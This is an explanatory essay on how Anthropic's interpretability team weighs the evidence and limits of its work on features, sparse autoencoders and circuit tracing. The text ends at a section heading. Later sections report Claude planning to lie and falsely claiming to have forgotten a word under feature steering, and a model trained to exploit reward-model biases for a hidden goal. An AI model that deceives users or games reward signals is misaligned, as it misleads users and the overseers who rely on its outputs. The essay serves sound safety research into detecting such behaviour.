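# How Anthropic's interpretability team describes the rigor and limits of its own findings

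## What does the team count as good evidence?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network works by taking apart the computation inside it. Developers train a network on examples, which sets millions or billions of numbers, called weights, whose individual purposes nobody chose. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tries to work out what those numbers do. Chris Olah, who long led the team, earlier worked on the same problem in image models at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers Olah one of the first people to attempt a systematic program to work out what happens inside neural networks.

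The team publishes mostly on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread (a transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models), which holds long papers, short regular updates and a few essays on method. The team has described its aim as reverse engineering. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article from the earlier work on image models, compares a network's weights to the machine instructions of a compiled computer program, from which the researcher has to work out what the program does.

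Interpretability researchers need a way to tell correct interpretations from merely plausible ones. The team relies heavily on close inspection of individual cases, and is more suspicious of scores and averages than is usual in machine learning. This view of evidence shaped the team's main papers.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, which combine numbers from the layer before and pass on a single number, the neuron's activation. Some neurons stand for one thing, which is convenient for researchers, but others don't. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found both kinds in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons each respond to curves at one particular angle, while another responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

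A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such neurons make it very hard to interpret a network's connections. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that one connection stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can consider them separately.

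The team's main explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This is geometrically possible because a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Features interfere only a little as long as few are active at once. Olah and colleagues thought they saw this in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

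Bricken and colleagues used a small calculation to show that a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Their example is a model with a single neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four equally common situations that are each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average prediction error of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two words, and the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7. So training favors the neuron with two meanings. From this argument and their own failed attempts to train cleaner models, they concluded that no change of architecture would produce language models whose neurons each have a single meaning.

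They looked for features instead. A feature, in the team's usage, is a direction in a model's internal activity that is taken to stand for one concept. Written out, the activity $\mathbf{x}$ of a layer is approximately

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. There are more directions than neurons, and on any one input most of the $f_i$ should be zero. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a computation. To test a claim about a feature or a circuit, researchers can make an intervention: they change a feature inside the model and observe the effect. Ablation sets the feature to zero, and steering pushes it up or down.

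The team has said that none of this vocabulary is settled. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), members of the team wrote that they did not really know what a "feature" is, although the idea was central to their research. They also allowed that splitting activity into features might be only a convenient way of viewing it that reveals some features and obscures others. Five months later, Bricken and colleagues still took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features, though they found it suggestive that similar features appear in different models.

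### Building up from small circuits

The team's view of evidence goes back to *Zoom In*, published in 2020, when the field had no shared way of judging interpretability research. Some researchers wanted a benchmark to score methods, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped human users. Olah and colleagues objected that such standards tend to measure whether a method is useful rather than whether its findings are true. They proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, and making falsifiable claims about it. Claims about a few connected neurons can be specific enough to falsify, while claims about a whole network are usually too vague. Someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

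Their case for the curve detectors shows how much evidence they thought one claim needed. They generated images that maximally excite the neurons, and got curves. They checked which photographs excite the neurons, then tested them on artificial curves with varied angles and backgrounds. When they rotated the photographs, one neuron stopped firing and its neighbor started. They read a curve-finding procedure off the incoming weights, and found that later neurons use the output to build circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a fresh copy by hand, following their explanation, and the copy behaved much like the original. They ruled out that the neurons often or strongly fire for something other than curves, but not that they sometimes do.

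Olah argues in *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023) for starting small because top-down searches succeed too easily. Image models reliably contain dog-head detectors, but the layer before the detector has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. A linear probe, a simple classifier fit to a layer's activity, will therefore appear to find a dog-head detector in that earlier layer, which may not have one. The same thing can happen with almost any plausible hypothesis, because a large network computes many things that correlate with it.

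Small circuits were supposed to provide what Olah called an epistemic foundation. Mathematicians rarely work from axioms, but they can fall back on them to check a proof. Similarly, researchers could talk about a model in broad, loose terms as long as they could reduce a disputed claim to statements about circuits. Olah wrote that with mechanistic interpretability "you can truly determine whether statements are true." The passage he quotes from *Zoom In* in support is more careful. It says that circuit claims are much smaller in scope than claims about a model's behavior, and that the large claims could *perhaps* be broken down into small ones. Nobody had done this for a language model in 2023, and Olah acknowledged that superposition had made the kind of structure seen in image models much harder to find in language models.

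Olah wanted such a foundation for safety reasons, hoping it would support claims such as "a model will never lie." Ordinary testing cannot establish such claims because it measures average performance on a sample of inputs, and the worst case may occur on an input nobody sampled. A complete set of a model's features might help, since researchers could go through the list and, in some sense, cover everything the model can do. That would require solving superposition and scaling the analysis to very large models. Olah also hoped that humans could do the analysis, because relying on another AI's audit would mean trusting that AI.

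Olah warns near the start of the essay that its contents are "extremely speculative and uncertain" and that it is far from clear any of it will be possible. Olah says the safety plan in particular has "a significant chance of not working."

### The case against summary statistics

Olah and Jermyn argued in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a March 2024 essay, that measurement can come too early. Their first example is Anscombe's quartet, a set of small datasets that share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Any single number hides most of the data behind it. This does limited harm in a mature field, where people have learned what the standard numbers leave out, but interpretability has no such numbers.

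Olah and Jermyn think interpretability lacks a short list of hypotheses that a measurement could decide between. A gravitational-wave experiment can test general relativity against a named rival. But a physicist in the 1800s who tested explanations of the Sun's energy against one another would have missed the right one, because nuclear physics was still unknown. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is closer to the second situation. To learn which hypotheses to consider, they think, researchers need to look at rich data that hasn't been reduced to a few numbers.

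They also accuse some of the literature of cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for work that has the outward form of science but lacks the substance. Such a paper defines a metric, asserts that it captures some interesting property, and then measures it carefully, with error bars. The assertion is the weak point, because measuring the metric carefully doesn't show that it captures the property. They suspect such papers are common partly because a familiar plot is easy to defend.

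The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a case in which the team was misled by its own statistics. The team was training sparse autoencoders, which are separate, simpler networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features. The usual training penalty keeps the number of active features low, but it also shrinks the activations of the features that remain. The team tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off and so stops pushing down on features that are already strongly active. The team was watching two statistics, how few features were active and how well the model still predicted text from the reconstruction, and the new penalty improved both, often by a wide margin. But when people looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret, because many were active far too often, some on more than 10% of inputs.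 The team could not fix this and dropped the idea.

This is decent evidence for the essay's point, with some qualifications. The team found the fault by inspection but explained it by counting how often features fired, which fits Olah and Jermyn's view that good metrics come from inspection. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread used a tanh penalty again in a different training recipe, so the failure was specific to one setup, not to tanh penalties in general. Also, being hard for people to interpret is a flaw if the goal is readable features, but it is evidence that the features don't match the model's real units only if we assume those units are readable, which is in dispute.

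### The signal of structure

If numbers are suspect and looking is subjective, researchers need another way to tell real observations from wishful ones. Olah and Jermyn's main answer is the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise or a measurement artifact. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object itself, even if nobody yet understands what. They call it an informal relative of statistical significance. A significance test checks whether the data fit a prediction made in advance better than chance would, while the signal of structure requires no prediction, only a pattern so intricate that chance is not a serious explanation.

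Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, published in the 1660s, are the team's model of good evidence. A flaw in a lens can produce a flare or a blur, but not rows of tiny walled chambers. Olah and Jermyn add that Hooke's discovery would stand even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and reported only this one. Their example from their own field is the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, which clearly have a pattern, though people can argue about what it means.

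Cherry-picked examples are good evidence only for claims that something exists. One slice of cork is enough to show that cells exist, but not that all living tissue is made of them. Likewise, a handful of beautiful features is weak evidence about the typical feature, or about how much of a model the features cover. Selected examples can also give a false picture of a single neuron. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to four kinds of input, and someone who saw only the Korean ones would take it for an excellent detector of Korean.

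A researcher can also observe a real pattern and explain it wrongly. *Zoom In* contains a good example, though it uses the example to make a different point. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. The first two, roughly that cells are the basic units of living things and the building blocks of organisms, are still familiar. The third, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong, even though Schwann had seen real cells clearly. Olah's dog-head example is similar. The probe's success in the earlier layer reflects real structure in the network, not noise or a measurement artifact, but the obvious description of that structure is mistaken.

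Structure in a result can also come from somewhere other than the network. Olah and Jermyn raise this problem themselves, using the example of saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network's answer. Some methods produce crisp, detailed maps mainly because the original photograph was crisp and detailed. The maps may still show something about the network, they say, but establishing that takes some other argument or experiment. More generally, a researcher has to rule out every other source of a pattern, including the input, before attributing it to the network. This is difficult with language models because their training text is already full of structure. Critics later raised this problem by running feature-finding methods on networks with random weights.

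The standard protects fairly well against mistaking noise for a discovery, and against instrument error where people understand the instrument. To guard against other errors, researchers need the slower methods of the curve-detector study, especially interventions whose results they predict beforehand. Olah and Jermyn would probably agree. They write that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and that the signal of structure is more compelling in combination with other evidence. They also count a principled understanding of what one is looking at as a sign of good work, such as knowing that a magnifying glass makes things bigger or that a network's weights are the basic material of its computation.

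This standard falls further short of the hope in *Interpretability Dreams* of showing that "a model will never lie", because that claim requires evidence that something is absent, and the signal of structure is evidence that something is present. The signal also works best on the most conspicuous patterns, which Olah and Jermyn expect to run out as the field matures, leaving questions that need more careful analysis. If a model had a rare and inconspicuous mechanism for deception, this standard would be especially unreliable for detecting it.

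### How the team labels its work

The team also tells readers how much weight to put on a given publication. Its long papers carry no special warning, but its fullest statements about rigor appear in work it labels as less formal. The team calls *Interpretability Dreams* an "informal note," warns that mistakes are "very possible," and asks readers to treat it as they would a colleague's informal remarks or a blog post. It introduces *Reflections on Qualitative Research* as a set of opinionated thoughts.

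The team asks readers to treat the results in its regular updates like preliminary findings a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. This wording was already there in May 2023 and is still in the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). It applies to a whole issue, so it doesn't help readers tell which findings are shaky. The team has sometimes flagged specific findings later. In the February 2024 update, the team's Tom Conerly reported a bug in the code for "ghost grads," a technique for dealing with features that stop activating during training. Fixing the bug made the training score worse. The team has since added a notice above the item saying that its views have changed and referring readers to the March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). There it reported that, after other changes and bug fixes, several training techniques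 it had earlier recommended no longer made a meaningful difference.

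## How did the team test its features, and what could it not measure?

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published the team's first thorough test of features in a language model. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its main processing block because it was roughly the simplest language model that nobody understood. Like larger models, it reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token.

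To find features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the block's activity. It works in two steps. The encoder turns the activity $\mathbf{x}$ into a strength for each feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max\bigl(0,\ [W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_e]_i\bigr)$$

Here $W_e$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned numbers, and any negative result becomes zero. The decoder then uses these strengths to add up the feature directions into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original activity. Training adjusts both steps to minimize

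$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Bigl(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\Bigr)$$

where $X$ is the set of training samples. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity, so most features end up at zero on any given input. The researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity.

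The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the model's activity, and spent most of their effort on one with 4,096. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method, because a more powerful algorithm might extract features from the activity that the model itself could not.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the features mean anything, so the team looked for a better measure of success. One idea was that the best features should give the shortest total description of the autoencoder and the data. But description length did not track how interpretable the features seemed, and by that measure runs with hundreds of features active at once could beat sparser ones. The team found no single metric satisfactory, so they looked at the features by hand, checked how many were in use and how often each fired, measured reconstruction error, and practiced on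 toy models where they knew the right answer.

### One feature in detail

Bricken and colleagues examined four features closely. These respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. They tried to establish five claims about each:

1. When the feature is active, the context is usually present (specificity).
2. When the context is present, the feature is usually active (sensitivity).
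3. The feature has a fitting effect on the model's output.
4. The feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. A similar feature turns up in another model.

Arabic script is convenient for testing specificity because a simple program can recognize it by its distinct range of characters. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active.

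The evidence for sensitivity is weaker. The feature's activity has a correlation of 0.74 with the program's output, and the feature often does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic feature fires there, so this feature is one of several that together detect Arabic.

For the third claim, the researchers ablated the feature, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. This is good evidence because the autoencoder gets no information about what the model does with the activity afterwards. If the feature were only a pattern in the text, there would be no reason for removing it to make predictions of Arabic worse.

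The neuron whose activity is most similar to the Arabic feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. In a second model, trained on the same text from a different random starting point, the team found a matching feature whose activity correlates with the first's at 0.91. The two features' effects on output tokens correlate much less, at 0.23. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to noise among tokens that hardly matter, since both features clearly promote Arabic tokens.

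The researchers call these features cherry-picked. They chose features whose context a program can recognize, which would be hard for text about fantasy games, for example. Still, the base64 feature has a correlation of only 0.38 with its program. The researchers attribute this to the program, which also counts hexadecimal strings, and they are probably right, because hexadecimal has its own feature. But the score is not a severe test of the feature if a low result can be attributed to the program.

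### The typical feature

To test features they had not picked, Bricken and colleagues had co-author Adam Jermyn score a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. They drew examples from equal intervals across each feature's or neuron's full range of activity, so that the strongest examples alone would not mislead him. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The scale ran to 14 and covered his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fit both the examples and the output tokens that the feature promotes.

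The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The gap is large, but the scores came from one rater, who was on the team. The analysis also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they never fired or fired extremely rarely.

The team then used automated interpretability, in which a language model writes an explanation of a feature and the researchers score how well that explanation predicts the feature's behavior. Claude predicted activity on unseen text much better for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the explanations to judge whether a feature or neuron promotes a given output token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore carry some information about how features affect the output, but they leave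 out a lot.

Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the work on a different one-layer model and published a comment alongside the paper. Nanda found that the core results seemed to replicate and that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. However, more than half of Nanda's features fired very rarely, and almost all of these shared the same encoder direction. Bricken and colleagues also found a cluster of very rare features and thought it was an artifact of training the autoencoder. Nanda could not interpret the shared direction, but found it again after training from other random starting points and took this as a sign that it was something real in the model.

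### How much of the layer the features explain

The features might be interpretable and still cover only a little of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues estimated their coverage with a measure now known as loss recovered. They replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the damage with what happens when the layer's activity is set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

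Each $L$ is the model's average prediction error under that condition. The autoencoder with 4,096 features recovered 79%. One with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues asked readers to take these numbers with "a significant grain of salt." They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last. They also doubt that every feature counted in the score has a single clear meaning. But they still think the measure reflects something real, because their ablations show the model using particular features in the expected way.

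Critics of the measure object that setting activity to zero is too easy a baseline to beat. Suppose a model has an error of 2, which rises to 13 when the activity is set to zero and to 3 when the reconstruction is used. The loss recovered is then 10/11, or 91%. But an error of 3 might be typical of a much weaker model, trained with a small fraction of the computing power. Some critics would rather report that fraction of computing power. The objection is strongest when researchers zero everything that passes through the middle of a model, which stops the model from working. Bricken and colleagues zeroed only one block, and information could still flow around it, so their 79% is less inflated than a similar score for a whole model would be.

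### Does the structure come from the model or the text?

To check that the features reflected the model and not just patterns in its text, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model's activity. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activity a richer structure than the text alone would. They gave no interpretability scores for this comparison, and invited readers to look at the features themselves.

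In 2025, Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights. Automated interpretability gave the resulting features scores similar to those of features from trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, published in December 2025, makes the broader argument that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that appeared to detect a dead salmon responding to photographs.

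These results undermine any claim based on how sensible a feature's activating examples look, including claims based on high automated scores for predicting activity. They weaken the evidence from ablating the Arabic feature much less. A random network has not learned to predict Arabic, so removing a feature from it could not selectively impair that ability. Jermyn's ratings are somewhere in between, because they took into account output tokens as well as examples. However, *Dead Salmons* extends its warning to some causal methods, so interventions also need a comparison with a random network.

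### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The team trained three autoencoders on the activity halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Roughly 12 million of the largest autoencoder's features became active at least once. Many features respond to the same concept in several languages, and some respond to images, even though the autoencoders were trained only on text.

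No simple program can recognize a concept like neuroscience, so the team had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each feature's description matched the text that activated it. For each of four showcased features, Opus rated about 1,000 pieces of text from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The team checked some of the ratings by hand. Strong activations matched the descriptions well, while weak ones matched much less often. For instance, the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

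Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that a name like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security. The name describes the strongest activations, but most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues partly expected this criticism and answered that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does. That answer is reasonable for explaining the model's behavior, but someone who used a feature as an alarm and ignored its weak activations would miss some real cases.

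Missed cases were a serious problem. In the paper, Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring sensitivity, or how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. They offered only a basic check, showing that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages. Two months later, in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, members of the team reported a proper test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of each concept to 160,000 short passages. The passages contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three showcased features failed to fire on most of the passages where their concept was clearly present. The brain-science feature missed a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibers, and the tourist-attraction feature missed one about Angkor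 Wat.

Other features often fired on examples of a concept that the tested features missed, so the autoencoder may spread a concept over a family of features. But the team could not explain every clear example they missed this way, and advised caution in how researchers talk about features. An inactive "deception feature" would therefore be poor evidence that a model is not deceiving anyone.

### Steering and ablation

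In their best-known experiments, Templeton and colleagues intervened on the model's features. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

The researchers tested another feature, for errors in code, more carefully. It fires on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose, and it also fires on other faults, such as division by zero. When the researchers raised its activation while the model read correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug. The researchers had based their interpretation only on texts that activate the feature, so these results are further confirmation that it also describes the feature's effects.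 But the experiments force the feature to values it never reaches in normal use, so they show what it can do, which may differ from what it ordinarily does.

Ablation tests a feature's effect by removing it. The team asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and removed each active feature in turn. The features that mattered most for the answer, "Sacramento", represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Several were far from the most active; the Lakers feature ranked 70th. When the team asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as they should, since that question doesn't depend on the state. Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked." On some other prompts, the method found only features related to the input or the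 output, and none for intermediate steps.

### No ground truth to check against

Templeton and colleagues list a deeper difficulty under the heading "Inability to Evaluate." They could study how to lower the training loss, but they had no ground truth to show whether a lower loss meant better features. They could not say how to weigh accuracy against sparsity, or how to tell whether they had weighed them well. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that the choice of sparsity matters a great deal because the wrong number of active features produces incorrect features. Researchers usually treat that number as a neutral setting.

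In August 2024 the team tried to build better tests. In one, Claude is shown two nearly identical sentences, only one of which contains a certain concept, and must predict which one activates a given feature. The team had noticed, for example, that a "flower" feature might fire on a description of one flower and not another. In Anthropic's update that month, the team called the tests "not comprehensive" and interpretability itself a nebulous concept. It also chose which tests to trust partly by checking whether their scores improved as the training loss fell. This was sensible given the team's experience, but it meant the new tests were not an independent check on the loss. In May, the team had said it had little confidence that this loss was the best proxy.

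There may also be no correct set of features to find. As autoencoders get larger, broad features split into narrower ones. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest Sonnet autoencoder, for example, becomes two in the next and eleven in the largest. The team had raised this doubt in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, in a note on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The features in those networks often looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit. The researchers had hoped that reconstruction would stop improving noticeably beyond some number of features, which would have suggested a true count, but they saw no such point. They could not rule out that the features were just clusters of similar images. They saw the same pattern in their language-model work, where they found interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the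 "true features" or that they had found them all.

### The features they didn't find

Templeton and colleagues were sure that they had not found all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. The model can list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. They estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with around a billion working features. A model could still represent a concept that lacks its own feature, for example by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state" to represent New York City. Even so, the team thought it quite likely that it was orders of magnitude short of a full set. With existing methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

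Olah made the same point in the July 2024 update, suggesting that most features may be too rare for current methods ever to detect. He called them the "dark matter" of neural networks. For example, the autoencoder had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighborhood has at least a hundred of these. This is a problem for safety researchers who hope to go through a complete list of features, because a rare but dangerous one could go undetected.

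In the same update, Olah wrote that superposition would have been the main obstacle a year earlier, but that there had been significant progress on it since. Olah saw five further hurdles and was fairly optimistic because researchers could work on them in parallel. Templeton and colleagues had described several obstacles in May. A model may spread one feature over several layers, so an autoencoder trained on one layer captures only part of it. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, may have its own form of superposition. Even if these problems were solved, there would be far too many features and circuits for people to examine one by one.

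### Features that look dangerous

Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and security flaws in code. When they turned up a feature for secrecy, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. They also told Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, which is impossible for a model of this kind. When they turned up a feature for internal conflict, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

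The team warns repeatedly against reading too much into the existence of features for lying, betrayal or dangerous AI. A model trained on a vast range of human writing has seen many stories about betrayal and killer robots, so it would be strange if it had no features for them. Knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and both are different from actually lying. When people asked Claude about itself, features for ghosts, robots and dangerous AI became active, but the team notes that Claude might use such a feature to explain that it is meant to be harmless. The team says it has not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. It thinks researchers should next find out when these features become active, for example when someone tricks the model into ignoring its safety training.

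## How much do the 2025 circuit diagrams show about the model?

Researchers can learn from a list of features what a model can represent, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. For that, they need to know how features affect one another. The team published two papers on this in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method and measures how well it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

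### Building the diagram

A transformer alternates between attention and blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The method replaces the MLPs with something easier to interpret and leaves attention unchanged.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activity at one point, so it leaves out the computation between points. The team instead used a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

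$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the model's activity at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ lists how strongly each of that layer's features is active, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. As with autoencoders, training penalizes both prediction errors and feature activity. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

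Letting features write to many layers makes the diagrams shorter. On a prompt that asks which country Copenhagen is in, a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may take some of those seven steps, in which case the shorter diagram misdescribes it.

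The researchers substitute the features for the MLPs, but the resulting replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. So for each prompt they add back whatever the features failed to capture, as "error nodes" that have no interpretation. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

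An attribution graph shows which features in this corrected replacement influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

An algorithm then prunes the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behavior that the graph explained. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group features with related meanings by hand. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

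### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin" 98% of the time. The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorized a link between the two cities.

The graph contains two routes from Dallas to "Austin". In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and name-a-capital groups make "Austin" more likely. The second is a shortcut, an arrow that runs directly from Dallas to the features promoting "Austin".

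Since the graph describes a replacement model, the researchers tested its claims on the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its features to minus two times their normal values. When they inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas features became inactive and the model named other state capitals, mostly Albany or Sacramento. When they inhibited the "capital" group, the Texas features stayed largely active, but the model stopped naming capitals. Inhibiting the group for the word "state" made little difference, and the model still answered "Austin" 91% of the time.

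Next, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features that are active when the prompt mentions Oakland instead. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople". The researchers had to turn up the Byzantine features eightfold, compared with twofold for California. They suggest that places other than US states may fit less naturally into this circuit.

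The swap is stronger evidence than the inhibition. Damaging a model can spoil an answer for many reasons, but the substituted features would be unlikely to produce the matching capital unless the model was using that intermediate step. The experiments therefore support a two-step computation on this prompt. They leave open how much the ordinary answer depends on that route rather than the shortcut, because in the swap the researchers overrode the Texas features with an amplified substitute.

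### What the interventions confirm

The researchers labeled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they could not adjust the descriptions to fit the results. They had more freedom in choosing how to intervene, which made it easier to get a positive result. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths somewhat ad hoc, and say they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

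Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. Suppose a graph says that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C promotes a word. To inhibit A, the researchers choose a layer and hold the MLP outputs up to that layer at values computed in advance, usually with attention fixed as well. The graph's arrow from A to B comes from the same fixed weights that carry the change in A to B. If B reads from a layer within that range, it has to respond as predicted, so the experiment tests only what happens to C and the word. For this reason, the team puts the most emphasis on effects on the model's output.

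One such test failed. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of features that represent being unable to answer, which are active by default in conversations. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. According to the graphs, a group of "unknown name" features promotes declining to answer, so activating this group should make the model decline to say which sport Michael Jordan plays. The researchers turned the group up twentyfold, and the model still didn't decline.

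Lindsey and colleagues say such failures were uncommon in their case studies. They tried to choose the cases before running the validation experiments, which makes the low failure rate more informative. But they had already selected prompts with interesting, readable graphs, so the rate could be higher on other prompts.

### A model with a hidden goal

The team also studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a secret goal. Its training data described supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit some of these biases. One supposed bias favored poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. The model began to add these rhymes, although nobody had trained it directly to do so.

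The researchers trained a new transcoder for this model and found a feature for the reward-model biases. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. When the model was asked for a one-line poem, inhibiting the related features cut the chance of the unrequested rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

This is good evidence that the features contribute to the behavior. The remaining 12% could come from other mechanisms, or from parts of this one that the features don't capture. On another prompt, where the model recommends chocolate as an ingredient for soup, the graph had stronger routes that bypassed the bias features. The researchers also knew about the hidden goal when they started, which makes the case a weaker test of whether they could discover an unknown one.

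### One prompt in four

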